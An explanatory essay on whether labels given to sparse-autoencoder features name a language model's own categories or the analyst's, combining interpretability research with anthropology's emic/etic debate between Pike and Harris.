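# Are labelled sparse-autoencoder features the model's own categories or the analyst's?

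## How a sparse-autoencoder feature gets its label

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to break that activity down into separate units called features. Each feature responds to some inputs and stays at zero on the rest. An SAE can have thousands or millions of features, too many for people to study one by one, so researchers usually have a second language model write a short description of each, called its label. Researchers use labels to find their way around a model's internals and, in safety work, to look for signs of deception, power-seeking and similar tendencies.

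Feature 2958 is an ordinary example from a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. A dictionary is the full set of features from one trained SAE, and this one has 16,384. Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features, lists four labels for feature 2958. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote two of them by the same method: "positive descriptions of people, experiences, and objects" and "specific numerical quantities and statistics related to experiences". Two of Google's Gemini models used another method and produced "Superlative adjectives followed by nouns" and "most notable aspects or instances". The directory also shows words that the feature makes more likely to come next, including "items", "things", "jobs" and "problems". These fit the superlative labels fairly well, as in "the most important things" or "the best jobs". The words it makes less likely are mostly French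 plural nouns such as "épaules" and "oreilles", which none of the four labels accounts for.

All four phrases name categories that an English speaker would recognise, but that does not show that Gemma sorts text by any of them. A label might name a distinction the model uses, or one that came from the analyst's tools, data and vocabulary and happens to fit the passages on which the feature fired. Anthropologists face a similar problem in fieldwork, where a category in their notes may belong to the people they are studying or only to the anthropologists themselves.

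### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called an activation, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In some parts of the network each number is the output of a single neuron, and a natural first guess is that each neuron stands for something.

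A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had already offered an explanation. A network can represent more properties of its input than it has neurons if each property gets its own direction, meaning its own mixture of neurons. When there are more directions than neurons, they cannot all be at right angles, so the presence of one property also produces a weak signal for several others. This interference reduces accuracy, but only slightly if each property is rare, because two rare properties seldom occur together.

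Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial properties into two numbers and then recover them. When the properties occurred all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the properties were rare, it stored extra ones at an angle to each other and filtered out much of the resulting interference. Storing more properties than there are numbers to hold them is called superposition. The experimenters had made up the properties, so they knew what a correct recovery would look like, but nobody has a list of the properties that a real language model stores.

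Bricken and colleagues give another reason for mixed neurons, one that does not depend on crowding. A model might have a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss, so training will tend to produce it. For reasons like this, researchers expected single neurons to mix concepts, though some later studies found neurons more readable than expected.

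### How the autoencoder works

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) sets out the remedy that superposition suggests. If every activation is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, it may be possible to recover the stock by looking for directions that can rebuild each activation a few at a time. Mathematicians call this task sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE is a cheap approximate way of doing it. For an activation x, the SAE's encoder computes a list f with one number per feature, and its decoder turns f into an approximation x′ of the original:

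f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Row i of the matrix W_enc, together with entry i of b_enc, is the rule for when feature i fires and how strongly. Column i of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts all these numbers to keep the following loss small over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ f_i

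The squared error is small when the reconstruction is close. The other term, the sparsity penalty, increases as features fire more strongly, and the researcher chooses its weight λ. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, using a penalty that multiplies each f_i by the length of the feature's direction. Without this factor, an SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the directions to compensate.

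A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take activations of only two numbers, (x₁, x₂), and three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that the first fires on bridges, the second on San Francisco and the third on the Golden Gate Bridge, by these rules, with b_dec at zero:

- bridges: ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- San Francisco: ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂)
- Golden Gate Bridge: ReLU(2x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 7)

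For the activation (3, 4), the sums inside the brackets are −1, −2 and 5, so f = (0, 0, 5). The reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exact. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5, all of it from the penalty. For a slightly different activation, (3, 3.8), the Golden Gate feature has a value of 4.7. The reconstruction is then (2.82, 3.76), which is a little off, and the loss is about 0.504.

Adding 3 of "bridges" and 4 of "San Francisco" also rebuilds (3, 4) exactly, but the penalty is then 0.7 instead of 0.5. Describing the activation as the Golden Gate Bridge or as a bridge in San Francisco gives zero squared error either way, so only the sparsity penalty favours the single feature. If the researcher had trained a dictionary with just the first two directions, only the two-part description would have been available.

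The SAE's loss does not depend on what the language model later does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues pointed this out and used each feature's effect on the output as a separate check. They also preferred the plain SAE to more powerful kinds of dictionary learning because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access. They were agnostic about whether models are in some sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", but they found similar features in different models and took this as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single network.

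### From feature to label

The features of a newly trained SAE have numbers but no labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline to label them. They ran 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public text collection, through a language model and its SAE and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it fired, and listed after each passage how strongly it fired. Many pipelines use only the passages where a feature fires most strongly, and Paulo and colleagues compared this approach with sampling from the full range of firing strengths.

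The marked passages then went to the labeller, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. It was instructed to describe concisely what the examples have in common, without listing possible interpretations, and could ignore uninformative examples. Another language model, the scorer, received the label with a mixture of passages and had to pick out those on which the feature fires. Its accuracy gave the label's score. Paulo and colleagues released the labels for several dictionaries through Neuronpedia. Writing labels costs about $200 per million features.

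In one of their worked examples, the labeller was given passages that included "will return to about its", "a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and goes on to mention returns, reversals and shifts of position, state or context. A person might have written "going back". The labeller used grammatical terms, and not quite accurately, since "return" in "a return of responsibility" is a noun.

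### Feature, label and concept

The phrase "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" combines three separate things: a feature, a label and a concept. The feature is a firing rule and a direction, both of them lists of numbers. The label is a phrase that a person or a language model attached to those numbers after reading some passages. The concept is what a reader then has in mind, which draws on what they already know about bridges and San Francisco.

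Even a good label may fit a feature's strong firing better than its weak firing. When the Golden Gate feature of Templeton and colleagues fires strongly, the text is almost always about the bridge, and the feature responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. When it fires weakly, the text may be about similar bridges, other San Francisco landmarks or monuments elsewhere. The model may use weak firing to register low confidence or a related idea, the SAE may have separated the directions imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong. Templeton and colleagues leave all these possibilities open, and expect the weakest firings to mean little. A reader who sees only the label will not know about this uncertainty.

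The gap between label and concept can be wider when the label is a loaded word. The same dictionaries contain features related to lying and deception, and Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Passages about lies are enough for an analyst to label a feature "deception", but a reader may take the label to mean that the model can lie or is lying. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a feature description as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves. They distinguish this from the claim that the model uses the feature in its own computation, which needs a different kind of evidence.

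### Where the analyst's choices enter

The analyst's choices enter at three points: the dictionary, the corpus and the words.

The most obvious choice researchers make about the dictionary is its size. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The 1-million SAE had one San Francisco feature, which split into two in the 4-million SAE and into eleven finer ones in the 34-million SAE. Since the model was the same each time, the number of San Francisco categories must depend partly on the dictionary's size. Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Researchers also choose the layer, the weight λ and the design of the encoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, for example, TopK SAEs, which keep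 a fixed number of features for each input, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold that each feature has to pass.

The corpus has two jobs. It supplies the activations on which the SAE trains, and here frequency matters a great deal: chemical elements that the text mentions often nearly always had a feature of their own in Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, and rarely mentioned elements did not. By their estimate, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion working features before it got one to itself. (They could not tell how far this reflects the SAE's training text and how far Claude's own, since the two were very similar.)

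The choice of corpus also affects which features get labels, because it supplies the labeller's passages. Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15% of the features in a large dictionary for Gemma 2 9B never fired on RedPajama-v2, compared with 1% on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data. A feature that never fires has no passages and so gets no label. The label also depends on which passages are selected. Given the passages where one feature fired most strongly, the labeller produced "The concept of a buffer" and a gloss about things that separate, shield or protect. Given passages from across the whole range of firing strengths, it produced a label that covers buffers, zones and cushions along with "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the heroine of a television series. The second label looks less like a concept than a string of letters with some meanings attached. But sampling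 widely doesn't always give a better label. For another feature, the strongest passages gave a clear label about food, leftovers and eating, while the wide sample gave a vague one about prepositions, articles and words of possession that predicted the feature's firing far worse.

A language model then writes the label. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that descriptions are highly sensitive to the prompt and to the model that writes them. The label also depends on what the labeller receives besides the passages. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) describes a feature that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled "citation numbers" when it was given only the tokens on which the feature fired. Lin then added a list of the tokens that came directly after them. Every one was "8", and the label became "say 8". The new label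 is a different kind of category, because it describes what the model will write next rather than what it has just read.

Small instructions about wording can change what a label means. Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a revision of an older labelling method, includes a request to leave out wording such as "phrases related to". This makes labels tidier, but it also turns "phrases related to justice", which describes a pattern in text, into "justice", which names an idea. Some labels are too broad. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a feature whose Neuronpedia label concerned web development and programming instructions. A passage about HTML, written to fit that label, left the feature at zero, while a passage about the programming language Dart drove it to 135.5, well above the highest value on Neuronpedia's record, 80.6. Narrowing a broad label may not always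 be possible, because a unit might represent a single concept for which humans have no word, as OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* acknowledged early on.

### From single neurons to public directories

That OpenAI project established the method on neurons in May 2023, before it was applied to SAE features. GPT-4 wrote labels for all 307,200 neurons of the much older GPT-2, and a little over 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, most of which they judged interpretable. Templeton and colleagues reached 34 million features in May 2024, although about 65% never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Neuronpedia began as a game in which people wrote explanations of neurons. It collected over 10,000 explanations, half of which outscored GPT-4's, before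 it switched in early 2024 to hosting tools and data for researchers.

In 2026 Neuronpedia offers a search over more than 50 million features and other directions. It hosts SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss, among other open models, as well as Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a suite for the Gemma 3 family. Its default labels still come from GPT-4o-mini, according to He and colleagues, though labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also available. Newer tools work from activations or feature directions instead of passages. Natural Language Autoencoders, which Neuronpedia added in May, translate a model's activations into text, and Neuronpedia has also tried them on SAE features. He and colleagues' SAEExplainer writes a label from a feature's direction. Its training favours labels that another model can use to write text that activates the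 feature, which ties the label more closely to the feature than a summary of passages does. But the training started from Neuronpedia's default labels, so SAEExplainer first learned how to word a label from GPT-4o-mini's examples.

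## What anthropologists mean by emic and etic

Even if GPT-4o-mini wrote a label, the label may describe something that the studied model does, so knowing who wrote it does not settle whose category it is. Anthropologists distinguish the two possibilities with the terms "emic" and "etic". An emic description uses the distinctions that matter within the system under study, whether or not its members can state them. An etic description uses categories that the observer brings and can apply to any case. The American linguist Kenneth Pike coined both terms in the 1950s by dropping the "phon-" from "phonemic" and "phonetic", and speech sounds are still the easiest way to understand them.

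### Sounds and phonemes

Phonetics is the study of speech sounds and how people produce them. In *Emic and etic*, a message to an anthropology mailing list, Salovesh (2000) describes how linguists practised phonetics until any two of them, listening to the same speech, would write down equivalent records. If a speaker closed both lips while the vocal cords vibrated, both linguists noted a "voiced bilabial stop", even if one wrote a Roman b and the other a Greek beta. The system works for any language. Linguists call a single sound in such a record a phone. Mostowlansky and Rota (2020), in their encyclopedia entry *Emic and etic*, point out that French "cher" and English "sheep" begin with the same phone.

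A phonetician with a good ear notices far more differences between sounds than any language uses to tell words apart. Phonemics is the study of which differences a particular language does use. English speakers hear "rip" and "lip" as different words, so r and l belong to different phonemes, the classes of sound that distinguish words. A Scot and a Londoner pronounce the r of "great" quite differently, but their listeners hear the same word, so both sounds belong to one phoneme.

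The same difference in sound can matter in one language and not in another. Salovesh, who spoke both English and Spanish, had to keep the vowels of "beat" and "bit" apart in English but could swap them in Spanish without being misunderstood. The two vowels are equally far apart in both cases and only the listeners' treatment of them changes, so a more sensitive microphone would not detect this.

Linguists find phonemes by exchanging one sound in a word for another and checking whether native speakers hear a different word. "Pit" and "bit" form a minimal pair, two items that differ in one respect only, and they show that p and b are separate phonemes in English. The p of "pot" comes with a puff of breath and the p of "spot" does not. Salovesh used to demonstrate this in class with a lighted match, which "pot" often blew out. These two sounds never occur in the same position in English, so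 no minimal pair can contrast them. Linguists assign them to one phoneme because they are similar and never produce a contrast in meaning, so even in phonemics the analyst has to decide what counts as similar.

### From speech to all behaviour

Pike taught at the University of Michigan and worked for the Summer Institute of Linguistics, a Christian organisation that translates the Bible into lesser-known languages. According to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he first became known for his textbook *Phonetics* (1943) and turned to the relation between language and culture in the 1950s. His main work on the subject came out in parts from 1954, with a second edition in 1967. In it he argued that speech and other behaviour form a single whole, which an observer can describe from either of two standpoints.

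According to Mostowlansky and Rota, a researcher writing an etic description uses a classification drawn up in advance for any culture, much as a phonetician uses the International Phonetic Alphabet. The classification might consist of formal criteria for telling statements, orders and promises apart. For an emic description, the researcher studies one culture at a time and tries to discover which patterns of activity its members treat as distinct, consciously or unconsciously. In one of Pike's examples, two identical statements are made in a parliament, one to get a bill passed and the other to delay it. They might count as the same act in an etic description but would count as different acts in an emic one.

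Pike also gave a criterion, which *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction* (Harris, 1976) quotes from the second edition. Two units differ etically when instruments can show a difference between them. They differ emically "only when they elicit different responses from people acting within the system". The criterion does not require people to be able to explain their responses, and most English speakers could not say what a phoneme is.

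Pike treated etic categories as a starting point. An observer has to begin with some classification, then refines it as the native distinctions become clear. In principle, an emic description eventually replaces the etic one entirely, though Pike thought this probably never happens in practice. Appell (1973), in *The Distinction Between Ethnography and Ethnology and Other Issues in Cognitive Structuralism*, explained that the phonetic alphabet works well as a starting point because it belongs to a procedure that leads from the general record to the phonemes of one language. Other categories that anthropologists apply everywhere, such as "family" or "descent", may have no such procedure. But Appell also doubted that anyone could do without outside categories, and asked how anyone could describe a system without reference to any other.

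A sparse autoencoder starts from the analyst's choices of size, layer and corpus. On this account, that is no objection to it, because every investigation has to start from choices of this kind. The important question is whether researchers have a procedure for getting from its features to the distinctions the model uses, and whether they carry it out.

### Harris and the last word

Marvin Harris, an anthropologist at Columbia University, adopted Pike's terms in the 1960s. Harris founded cultural materialism, which explains customs by the economic, biological and environmental conditions in which people live. Since people may be unaware of these conditions or mistaken about them, Harris needed descriptions that did not depend on their agreement. He therefore valued etic description in its own right, whereas Pike had treated it as a step towards emic description.

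In *Cultural Materialism* (1979), Harris defined the two terms by who judges the analysis. Informants, the members of the group who answer the fieldworker's questions, judge emic work. An emic analysis is adequate if it can generate statements that they accept as real, meaningful or appropriate. Observers judge etic work, and they may use categories that informants would find meaningless. An etic analysis is adequate if it leads to productive theories about why societies differ or resemble each other.

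Harris had already complained that Pike's phrase "different responses" was too loose. If it meant only watching how people react, observers would read their own ideas into what they saw. In a small Brazilian town, Harris noticed children coming to school in one shoe. The children and their parents said that two shoes were better, and that siblings were sharing a pair to save money. An observer who hadn't asked could reasonably have guessed that the children liked going barefoot and found one shoe better than two. Harris concluded that one has to ask people to find out what is in their heads.

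Harris made a similar point about language, using videotapes of New York households. In one, a mother told her eight-year-old son twelve times in 34 minutes to leave the dog alone. Anyone who knows English can classify each utterance as a request, and Harris called this surface meaning etic. Whether she expected the boy to obey or only wanted to show disapproval is an emic question that viewers cannot answer from the tape. A language model that labels features from passages is in much the same position as those viewers. It can identify what the passages are about, as any competent reader could, but not what the model being studied does with them.

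Ethnographers who ask informants about their categories may teach them what to answer. In *The Rise of Anthropological Theory* (1968), as Mostowlansky and Rota report, Harris objected that "the ethnographer teaches the informant how to teach the ethnographer" to think in emic terms. Harris's census work in Brazil suggests how this could happen. When he asked who lived in a house, people answered by the local idea of living there, which left out godchildren and servants who were permanent residents. Harris therefore wrote special instructions for counting them, and an assistant who had learned these instructions then collected data that Harris considered just as etic as his own. Harris taught the assistant deliberately, but a fieldworker could teach an informant by accident, through the wording of the questions or by showing more interest in some answers than in others, and would then mistake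 what the informant had learned for native knowledge.

### The male calves of Kerala

Harris's best-known example comes from Kerala, in southern India, where he asked farmers why their cattle died. They all insisted that they would never shorten an animal's life by killing or starving it, and they supported the Hindu ban on slaughtering cattle. But the records of their herds showed only 67 males for every 100 females among calves under a year old. The farmers knew that males died more often and said that males were weaker. When Harris asked why, some replied that males ate less than females, and a few added that males got only a few seconds at the mother's udder. Harris's own explanation, which no farmer mentioned, was that Kerala had little use for draught animals, so farmers had a reason to raise the females and let the males die.

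Harris supported it with a comparison to the northern state of Uttar Pradesh, where economic and ecological conditions were different and there were more than 200 oxen for every 100 cows. If male calves were simply weaker, they should be scarce there too. The comparison is not exact, since one figure is for calves and the other for adult cattle, and neither shows what farmers intended. Still, farmers' needs explain the reversal much more easily than natural weakness does. *Bovine Sex and Species Ratios in India* (Vaidyanathan, Nair and Harris, 1982) later returned to the subject.

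The farmers said that a calf's sex did not affect how they treated it, since every calf had a right to live, but they gave male and female calves different amounts of time at the udder. For Harris, the finding that sex affected treatment is etic, because it rests on observation and counting and the farmers would have rejected it. By Pike's criterion it could well be emic, because people acting within the system respond differently to male and female calves. Similarly, a distinction might affect a language model's output even if the model generates text denying that it makes the distinction.

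### The debate of 1988

Pike and Harris appeared together before about 600 people at the 1988 annual meeting of the American Anthropological Association in Phoenix. Thomas Headland, who organised the session, had found people using "emic" and "etic" to mean verbal and nonverbal, specific and universal, and even description and theory. But Mostowlansky and Rota show from the published papers that Pike and Harris disagreed about more than how to use the terms.

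Pike argued that people think and speak about the world through the categories of their culture. A family can say that it is having breakfast, and not just eating together in the morning, only because its culture has a category of breakfast. Scholars, he added, also grow up and train in a culture, and may not notice how local their point of view is. He concluded that the categories scholars call etic are the emic categories of a scientific community and have no special status, a view he had reached as early as 1954.

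Harris accepted that scientists have emic categories of their own, but thought them a special kind, because scientists adapt them to the task of building a comparative science of society. Harris judged etic categories by whether they help to predict or explain how societies differ, regardless of whether the people described would recognise them. Harris also warned that if etic categories were only one community's emics, anthropologists would have to give up hope of a science of social life. That would be a reason to hope Pike was wrong, but it doesn't show that he was. Earlier, in 1976, Harris had compared the phrase "the emics of the observers" to Bishop Berkeley's idealism and suggested that anyone who believed it should doubt that observers exist. This answer does little to refute Pike, because Pike needed to claim only that observers' categories have a history.

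Harris's better argument is his appeal to prediction. Both the farmers and the anthropologist had learned their categories somewhere, but only the anthropologist's explanation fits Uttar Pradesh as well as Kerala. This answers Pike's charge that etic categories have no special status. It does not make them native, because a category can predict what people do without playing any part in how they do it. Similarly, a high score for a feature label is the kind of success Harris asked of etic categories, but the model may still not use the category that the label names.

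The idea behind Pike's conclusion reappeared nearly thirty years later in the title of Marshall Sahlins's article *In anthropology, it's emic all the way down* (2017). Sahlins was replying to comments on an earlier article, including Carlo Ginzburg's *On dichotomies* (2017). Taken literally, the title means that every category is native to somebody. Even so, one can still ask whether a particular category belongs to the people under study or to those who study them, and the same question arises for a language model and its analysts.

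### Why the terms lost ground

The discussion of emic and etic largely ended soon after the 1988 meeting. Mostowlansky and Rota give several reasons. Harris was still the main promoter of the terms, and by then his colleagues considered him old-fashioned. Postcolonial and poststructuralist thought had turned many anthropologists against large cross-cultural comparisons and claims to scientific objectivity, and interest in Marxian materialism fell for a time after the Cold War ended. In linguistics, Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar had long since displaced Pike's approach. These are mostly changes in what scholars wanted to study. None of them is evidence against the underlying distinction between sound differences that can change an English word, such as r and l, and those that can't, such as a Scottish r and a London one.

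Anthropologists still use "emic" loosely for the point of view of the people a researcher talks to, but they now rarely use "etic". Both terms have spread to other fields, including cross-cultural psychology, management studies, history and the study of religion.

The loose use makes it easy to take "emic" to mean "the insider's opinion", and the published version of the 1988 debate is subtitled *The Insider/Outsider Debate*. Salovesh, who had discussed the terms at length with both men, blamed Harris for this reading and argued that Pike meant something else. An emic analysis takes data that insiders and outsiders alike can learn to perceive, and classifies them by the differences that matter in one system. For example, a foreign linguist can work out the phonemes of English, which native speakers usually cannot list unless they have studied them. Salovesh's criticism was a little unfair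 to Harris, who in 1988 also preferred "emic" and "etic" to "insider" and "outsider" because they refer to what the observer does to obtain a description. Sutcliffe, in *The Insider/Outsider Debate*, a later book on the study of religion, likewise considers the pair a stronger research tool than the vague contrast between insiders and outsiders.

An etic description requires explicit categories and a method that other observers can repeat, so an outsider's impression is not automatically etic. According to a teaching page from the University of Hawaii, most people, inside a culture or outside it, interpret behavior in light of their own culture, which is ethnocentric.

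In two censuses on the Pacific island of Truk, the anthropologists John Fischer and Ward Goodenough classified the same households differently. Some married couples lived with the husband's father, and Fischer called this patrilocal residence. As Harris recounts, Goodenough classified it as avunculocal, meaning residence with the husband's mother's brother, even though that uncle lived elsewhere. He reasoned that the Trukese traced descent through women and so, by their own principles, could not be choosing to live with a father. Both men were outsiders, but only Goodenough was trying to use the distinctions by which the Trukese themselves chose where to live, and he could have been wrong about those distinctions.

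### Contrast and assent

Pike's criterion and Harris's definition suggest two ways to test whether a category is native. In a contrast test, the researcher changes one thing, keeps everything else the same and looks for a different response. In an assent test, the researcher puts the results of an analysis to an informant, who accepts or rejects them. Linguists often combine the two by asking a speaker whether two sounds make the same word or different ones.

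A contrast test can reveal distinctions that nobody can put into words, but it depends on having the right pair. If the two items also differ in a way the researcher has overlooked, people may be responding to that difference instead. For some distinctions, like the one between the p's in "pot" and "spot", the language has no such pair. A successful test shows that a difference matters but doesn't provide a name for it. English speakers' responses to "pit" and "bit" show that p and b contrast, but the description of b as "voiced" comes from phonetics.

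An assent test is more useful when the analyst wants to know how people understand what they are doing, as with the children's shoes. It is weaker when people have no conscious access to the answer. For example, only the first p of "paper" has a puff of breath, and speakers cannot tell by reflection whether the two p's count as the same sound. Harris therefore asked informants to approve only the words and sentences that the analysis produces, not the analysis itself. Informants may still agree with something false, as the Kerala farmers did about their calves, or repeat what the fieldworker has taught them. They may also accept the results of two rival analyses equally, a familiar problem in the study of kinship terms.

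Neither Pike nor Harris had language models in mind, though Harris remarked in 1976 that, apart from humans, only "a computer and a few chimpanzees" could take part in conversations involving requests for information. Other animals have to be studied without an informant. A researcher can play a duck call to a duck and watch what it does, but for Harris the result would still be etic because the researcher hasn't questioned the duck. By that rule, any finding made by altering a model's activations and observing its output would also be etic, however directly it revealed the distinctions the model uses. Pike's criterion depends on the response rather than on a conversation, so it doesn't make all such findings etic. It is therefore the better guide to whether a feature's label names one of the model's own categories.

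Harris's assent test is still useful here. *Our Words, and Theirs* (Ginzburg, 2013) opens by quoting the French historian Marc Bloch, who envied chemists because the things they study cannot name themselves. An SAE feature cannot name itself either, but the model it comes from can readily produce a name if asked, and that name may be no more reliable than the farmers' account of their calves.

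## What would make a category the model's own

Pike's criterion asks whether a difference changes how people respond when they act within a system. For a language model, it is not obvious what should count as a response. An analyst who calls a distinction the model's own could mean at least four things:

- Readability: an observer can tell from the activations alone on which side of the distinction an input falls.
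- Use: the model's later computation treats the two sides differently.
- Training: the distinction arose as the model learned from text, and the untrained network did not have it.
- Report: the model states the distinction correctly when someone asks.

These criteria give different answers about the puff of breath in "pot", which is missing in "spot". A microphone picks it up, and English speakers learned as children where to produce it, so the two p's would be distinct by both readability and training. Linguists count them as one phoneme. Report is unreliable, as English speakers' phonemes and the Kerala farmers' calves showed. The use criterion is the only one that gives the linguists' answer, and it is also closest to Pike's own wording. But some hard cases show that "use" has to mean more than "something changes in the output".

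### Distinctions that nothing uses

Being readable from a model's activations is a very weak standard for calling a category the model's own. Researchers usually test readability with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. Suppose someone picks 2,000 common words, each a single token for Gemma-2-2B, and tosses a coin for each word. Before its first layer, Gemma represents each token by a fixed list of 2,304 numbers. A probe can separate heads from tails if there is a direction w whose dot product with a word's list is 1 for every heads word and −1 for every tails word. That makes 2,000 equations in 2,304 unknowns, which have a solution however the coins fell, provided the lists are linearly independent. The probe will also work on these words in new passages, because each word's list is the same everywhere. Gemma cannot be using the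 distinction, since its training ended before anyone tossed the coins.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a less contrived case. A small model computes some function of two numbers, x and y. In the data, every pair (x, y) lies on one complicated curve, but the model treats x and y as independent. The curve will still show up in the activations, because they are transformations of the data, and an analyst could easily mistake it for something the model has learned. Real text contains far more regularities than a finite model can use.

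### A model that never saw Wikipedia

An SAE might turn such regularities into features. In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...*, StefanHex imagines a language model trained on the Pile without its Wikipedia articles, and an SAE trained on that model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. StefanHex expects the SAE to find features for Wikipedia's citation syntax or its objective style. These would not be features of the model, because it was not trained on Wikipedia and so would have no direction dedicated to it.

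The worry has some mathematical support. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that the best directions for a sparse dictionary depend on which features occur together in the data, so changing the corpus can change the directions even when the model stays the same. StefanHex objects to features that exist only because a concept is common in the corpus, but not to an SAE missing a concept that its corpus lacked. Training the SAE on the model's own training text would not fully solve this, because the model does not necessarily use every concept that appears often in that text.

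The imagined feature passes the readability test but fails the training test. It is less clear than StefanHex suggests whether the model uses the feature. A model trained on scientific papers will have learned directions for brackets, numerals and references, and the "Wikipedia citation" direction may be a mixture of these. If so, pushing an activation along it would change the output only because this also pushes the activation along the component directions. Similarly, English speakers notice a Zulu click and may react to it, though no two English words differ by a click. To count the Wikipedia feature as the model's own, an analyst would have to find a response to the mixture that its components do not explain.

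### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They worked with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they compared the trained model with three random versions:

- the network as it stood before training
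- a network with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn to match the mean and spread of the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained model's token vectors left in place

In a control experiment, the trained model received a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on all of these and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and also scored them. To score a label, it used the label to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the right ones. The score is the chance that it rates a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. For the smallest model, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one. One feature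 from a fully randomised network fired on the word "vegetables", and its label, which described the word and its links with food and health, scored 0.960.

A network with random weights can produce such a feature because it still gives each word the same starting vector every time. Heap and colleagues show with a simple model why the later layers need not destroy this information. Suppose an activation is x = Dz + ε, where z is a sparse list of properties, D holds their directions and ε is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

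Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the sparse list z is the same, so an SAE may be able to recover it. The sparseness comes from language, where any given word is absent from most places.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not capture. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's firing was spread over different tokens, with zero meaning that the feature fired on only one token. In the random networks, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, and some features fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels. They therefore conclude only that a high average score does not show that SAEs have found something learned, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

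The "vegetables" feature also shows that a model doesn't necessarily use a distinction just because changing the activation along its direction changes the output. The random network's output would change too, because random weights pass on almost any change, but nothing about them would make it change more for this direction than for any other. A category can be emic only in a system that ignores some differences, as English listeners do when they respond to the difference between r and l but ignore differences of accent. A better definition is that a model uses a distinction if, on the activations that ordinary text produces, its later computation responds to that distinction more than to other differences of similar size. StefanHex proposes a related test, which is whether anyone can tell five real SAE features from five invented ones with similar properties without consulting the dataset.

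### When an edit shows use

Researchers usually test whether a model uses a feature by editing an activation and looking at the output. But experiments by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, suggest that an edit can work without singling out the model's own units. The team trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with restricted versions, including one in which every feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. The restricted SAEs came close to the ordinary ones in explaining the activations (0.79 against 0.85) and in label scores (0.87 against 0.90), and they edited the model's behaviour just as precisely (0.73 against 0.72). Their directions were not wholly random, since 37 degrees leaves room for some learning. Still, if two dictionaries support equally precise edits, the edits cannot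 show which of them the model uses.

The size of an edit also affects what it shows. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features points out that researchers often turn a feature up to five or ten times its typical strength. The resulting change shows that the feature's direction has an effect when amplified, but not that the model relies on it when reading ordinary text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* adds that an edit can have the intended effect by activating a normally inactive pathway through the network.

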